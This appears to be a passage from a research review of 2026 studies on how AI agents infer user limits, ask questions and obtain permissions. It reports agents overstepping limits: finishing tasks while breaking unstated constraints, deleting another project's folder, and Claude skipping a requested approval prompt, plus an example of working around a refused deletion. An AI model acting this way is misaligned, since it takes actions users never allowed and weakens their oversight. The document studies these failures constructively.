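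Huang and colleagues tested how well agents respect limits that are stated vaguely or not at all. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions and reporting on access logs, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model information and carries out its actions), for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored every run against the limits in the complete version.

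| Version | Finished the task | Respected the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous limits | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |

Agents finished the task about as often without the limits as with them, but every run that finished broke at least one limit. A user who looked only at the result might not notice.

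The 4.7% figure partly reflects how the test was designed. The environments include tools that can access protected information, and in one scheduling task the researchers removed the restriction on access from the request. A careful person might also have used those tools if nobody had told them not to.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test is fairer in this respect, because the agent can discover each hidden requirement by exploring its environment. Their 205 scenarios take place on a simulated iPhone, and the agent can't ask the user anything. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, taking one earbud each. The agent has to notice that stereo sound would give each person only half of the audio.

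GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, meeting every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on scenarios involving irreversible harm, with 50.0%. These scores look low partly because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any scenario that all the leading models passed. Companies have since released stronger models.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful attempts in which the agent could have found what it needed. They found that agents often acted on what they first saw, without checking for details such as calendar conflicts or existing settings. An agent clearing an inbox could avoid this by checking the user's folders before deleting anything.

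### Too few questions, and often the wrong ones

Agents in Huang and colleagues' tests could stop to ask, although nobody answered. To estimate the effect of full answers, the researchers replaced the scores of runs that asked with scores from the complete version. Estimated success rose by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the limits were missing. An agent without a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, while one that doesn't know about a limit can carry on.

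How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. With one harness, agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A company may therefore be able to change how often its agent asks without changing the model.

*iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone agents on details that they can find in the user's history and others that only the user can supply. By default, the best agent asked for only 44.3% of the details that required a question. Between 60% and 77% of the questions agents asked were necessary. Adding a separate phase for clarifying questions made agents ask for more of what they needed and complete more tasks, but also increased the share of unnecessary questions.

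*PersonaCUABench* (2026) shows a similar pattern with newer models. On information tasks, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% about one the user had already stated, and 23% about neither.

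Some of the questions about stated requirements were useful. When users told the agent to let them review an action first, it asked in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm. In the other 22%, it didn't ask, though it may sometimes have stopped before the final step. When users told it to go ahead, it asked in 16% of cases. Agents were therefore much better at following a stated wish to be consulted than at finding out what the user hadn't mentioned.

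An agent that asks about everything will eventually ask the right question, so a good test also has to penalise unnecessary questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides three to five obstacles in each coding or database task and scores agents using F1, normally calculated as 2PR/(P + R). Precision (P) is the share of the agent's questions that were needed, and recall (R) is the share of obstacles it asked about.

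Suppose a task has four obstacles. An agent that asks 20 questions and covers all four has a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%, for a score of 0.33. An agent that asks only two questions, both necessary, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, for a score of 0.67. Scoring permission requests this way could favour the wrong agent. If one of the two questions the second agent missed was about deleting the only copy of a contract, most users would have preferred the agent that asked 20 questions.

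Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. In *HiL-Bench*, a model rewarded for a higher score found more obstacles, asked fewer unnecessary questions and completed more tasks. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), which was trained differently, asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask 83.95% of the time. *CLEAT* tested whether the agent asked before answering, so the result is weak evidence of whether it would ask before deleting something.

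### Reusing one approval

An earlier approval can also tell an agent what the user will accept. The difficulty is knowing how far it extends. "Always allow" often covers a whole tool, so a user who lets an agent search one folder may unknowingly let it search all of them. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, propose a system called ConLeash that keeps an approval within set bounds:

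1. A language model describes each proposed action by where the information comes from, where it is going, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does to it, such as reading or deleting.
2. Other software, which doesn't use AI to decide, compares this description with earlier approvals. If one of them covers the action in every respect, the action runs.
3. Otherwise, the user sees a prompt with a choice of scopes, such as this file, this folder or the whole project.
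4. The scope they choose for a lasting approval becomes a rule for later actions.

Users can also write limits in their own words, such as never sending files from outside a project folder to other people. No later approval overrides these limits.

An agent clearing an inbox might ask to archive a newsletter, and the user could approve this for everything in the newsletter folder. The agent would then archive the rest without asking. It would still have to ask before deleting any of them, because deletion has a different effect, and before replying to a colleague, because information would leave the account. But if a shop's receipts also arrive in that folder, the approval would cover them too.

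Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, 13 of whom said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. Each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary menu of "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". With ConLeash, they gave a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary menu. These permissions let 41.9% of actions run without a new prompt. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

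People therefore seem more willing to give a lasting permission when they can limit it. The study doesn't show that they chose the right limits, since someone might pick one as broad as "whole project" to avoid more prompts. To find out, researchers would have to ask participants later whether they were happy with everything their rules had allowed.

In three further tasks, the same people wrote limits in their own words, and ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48. The three failures involved vague limits, such as "don't touch my photos". ConLeash also cannot represent "allow this for today", which may be all a user clearing an inbox wants to grant.

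### Learning from decisions and corrections

Software can work out a scope from what users do instead of asking them to choose one. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from the developer's approvals, refusals and corrections. The agent saves corrections as short notes and gives the relevant ones to the model during later tasks. It also trains a statistical model to score each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions.

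In Shukla and colleagues' example, an action that scores above 0.90 runs silently. One that scores between 0.20 and 0.90 also runs, but the agent flags it for the developer to review later. Below 0.20, the agent asks first. Fixed limits, such as never changing a certain folder, override the score. The developer can see what Hedwig has learned and withdraw trust on one topic without erasing the rest.

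Suppose a similar agent had spent a month watching a user clear out their inbox. The user approved archiving every time, refused one deletion and once moved a receipt back to the inbox. The agent would probably archive newsletters silently and have a note about receipts. Deleting old newsletters might score 0.5, so the agent would delete them and tell the user afterwards. That works if the messages go to a trash folder, but not if the deletion is permanent. Hedwig doesn't yet take reversibility into account, so the user would need a fixed limit to prevent permanent deletion without permission.

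The evidence for Hedwig is thin because Shukla and colleagues didn't test it on any real developer's history. They invented one cautious and one permissive developer, trained Hedwig on 20 decisions from each, and had it complete two small coding tasks once per developer. Another language model judged when Hedwig should have asked for approval. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that needed approval and two that didn't. Claude Code, which received the same preferences in written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

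The published weights are also puzzling. The cautious developer refused risky kinds of change, yet by the paper's definition, the weight Hedwig learned for this feature made it slightly more likely to approve them. Other features may have outweighed this one, or the sign may be reversed in the paper.

### What an approval proves

Hedwig treats an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins, and then skips a check-in for low-risk plans. But Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's August figure, so many would pass this threshold whether or not they wanted fewer check-ins.

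An approval is stronger evidence of what a user wants when the user reads requests carefully. Suppose the software starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a user is happy with an agent deleting newsletters. If the user approves every request they are happy with and a share m of those they aren't, each approval multiplies those odds by 1/m.

If m is 30%, one approval raises the odds to 3.3 to 1. If m is 86%, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, one approval raises them only to 1.16 to 1, and reaching 3.3 to 1 takes eight approvals. This assumes the user makes a fresh decision each time. If they click "Allow" eight times out of habit, the last seven approvals barely raise the odds.

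An approval also applies to particular circumstances. A user who lets an agent delete a newsletter today may be reacting to the sender, the message's age or a nearly full mailbox, and the click doesn't show which. The agent can learn more from an edit. If the user removes three receipts from a list of messages to delete and approves the rest, the agent has evidence of both what the user wants to keep and what they will let it delete. It could then propose a rule, such as "archive newsletters but keep anything with an order number", for the user to confirm or change.

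Refusals are rarer but can be just as ambiguous. Suppose the agent asks to permanently delete 400 newsletters and the user says no. The user may want to keep the newsletters, or may only object to permanent deletion. If the agent moves all 400 to a trash folder that empties automatically after 30 days, it has avoided the refused action, but the newsletters may still end up permanently deleted.

A prompt could let users make the distinction that Salerno and colleagues call for by offering both "not like this" and "don't do this at all" as ways to refuse. If the user only clicks "Deny", it is safer to assume that they object to the result. The agent can continue with other parts of the task and ask before it tries to reach the same result another way.

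### Letting a model judge each action

Automated review infers the user's limits separately for each action. The reviewing model compares the proposed action with the task and the company's rules about what is risky, so it can consider details that a standing rule misses, such as whether a message looks like a receipt. But it can read more into a request than the user meant, and "clear out my inbox" could lead to the same mistake as the "clean up" request in Anthropic's evaluation.

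Michael and Roesner found that Claude's chatbot sometimes skipped an approval prompt the user had asked for. They set creating email drafts to "Needs approval" and asked Claude to write an email. It created the draft without asking, and a log in the browser recorded that no approval was required. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026.

Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the user's request. A model's account of its own behaviour may be unreliable, but the inference would be sensible, since someone who asks for a draft presumably wants one. But it settles only whether the task covers the action. The user had also expressed a permission preference, and the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". Codex handled this more openly, with a switch for automated review that is off by default, but the switch applies to every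 tool in the session.

A reviewer that looks for danger can also miss actions that go beyond what the user agreed to. Li and colleagues collected 50 work sessions from six developers and replayed them through Claude Code's automated review and through ConLeash. They judged that 291 of the 1,435 actions went beyond an earlier approval. Automated review stopped six of these and ConLeash stopped 278. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and automated review allowed this as an ordinary file operation.

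This comparison favours ConLeash because it uses ConLeash's own definition of going too far. The developers might have been happy with many of the 291 actions, and a permission prompt for each would have interrupted them at every fifth action. Still, the deleted folder is the kind of case users worry about, and a reviewer could catch more such cases if it also had a record of what the user had approved before.

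Participants in Li and colleagues' study were wary of automated review. Fourteen of the 16 would use it only for low-stakes tasks. All 16 preferred ConLeash in an example where automated review classified an action as safe and ConLeash would have prompted the user. However, they had just been using ConLeash, and because the example was hypothetical, they didn't have to deal with the extra prompt.

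### Fewer questions without more guessing

A designer can also reduce the number of prompts by making the agent's actions depend less on knowing the user's limits.

| Method | Works well for | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Preview of the result | Bookings, posts, changes to a document | The price or document changes before the agent acts |
| One approval for a group | Archiving or sorting many similar messages | An important exception is hidden in the group |
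| Spending limit | Rides, groceries, other routine purchases | The user objects to the purchase itself, or small sums add up |
| Draft | Emails, forms, public posts | The matter is urgent, or the user sends the draft unread |
| Delayed execution | Deletions, messages that can wait | The user doesn't look in time, or an offer expires |
| Undo | Archiving, calendar entries, most settings | Somebody has already read or acted on the change |

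A preview shows the user what they will get, such as a ride's price and pick-up point. If the price then rises, the agent needs a new approval. Previews are less useful for changes too large to check on one screen.

An agent can group 400 permission requests into one, but "Archive 400 messages?" is hard for a user to answer well. The agent could sort the messages by risk, putting newsletters in one group and anything with an attachment, an order number or a familiar sender in another. The user could then approve the first group quickly and check the second more carefully. Grouping works badly if it mixes actions with different consequences, since a user who agrees to archive newsletters may not notice that the same button also deletes old drafts.

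A spending limit needs a total as well as a maximum for each purchase. With a limit of $25 per purchase, an agent could buy both the $12 insurance and the $25 lounge pass from Yan's experiment, and spend $37 on things nobody requested. Even a total limit only controls how much the agent spends, so the agent should buy only what the task requires and ask about anything else.

Drafts work well for messages because they don't commit the user to anything. The reply to the colleague can wait in the drafts folder until the user reads it, changes the tone and presses "send". Reviewing the draft takes less effort than writing the message, and users don't have to explain beforehand what they would never say to a colleague. A draft is little help when the agent has to answer within a minute or during a phone call.

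A delay protects the user only if they look before it ends. Suppose the user checks on the agent at random moments, once every two hours on average. If the agent holds an email for ten minutes, the chance that they will see it in time is only about 8% (1 − e^(−10/120)). The chance rises to 63% with a two-hour delay and almost 100% with a full day. A one-day delay is fine for deleting newsletters but too long for the airport ride.

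An agent can act immediately if the user can undo the action, which requires the agent to save the earlier state and the user to be able to find out what changed. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of what agents had done. For an inbox, the record could be a list of archived messages with a button to restore each one. Undoing a sent message doesn't help once a colleague has read it, so a draft is the better choice there.

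For "clear out my inbox", an agent could archive the newsletters with an undo button, ask once about a group of deletions and keep them in the trash for 30 days, and leave the reply as a draft. The user would answer one question and press "send" once. These methods don't help with the bank records in the trip example, so the agent has to ask before opening them or leave them closed.
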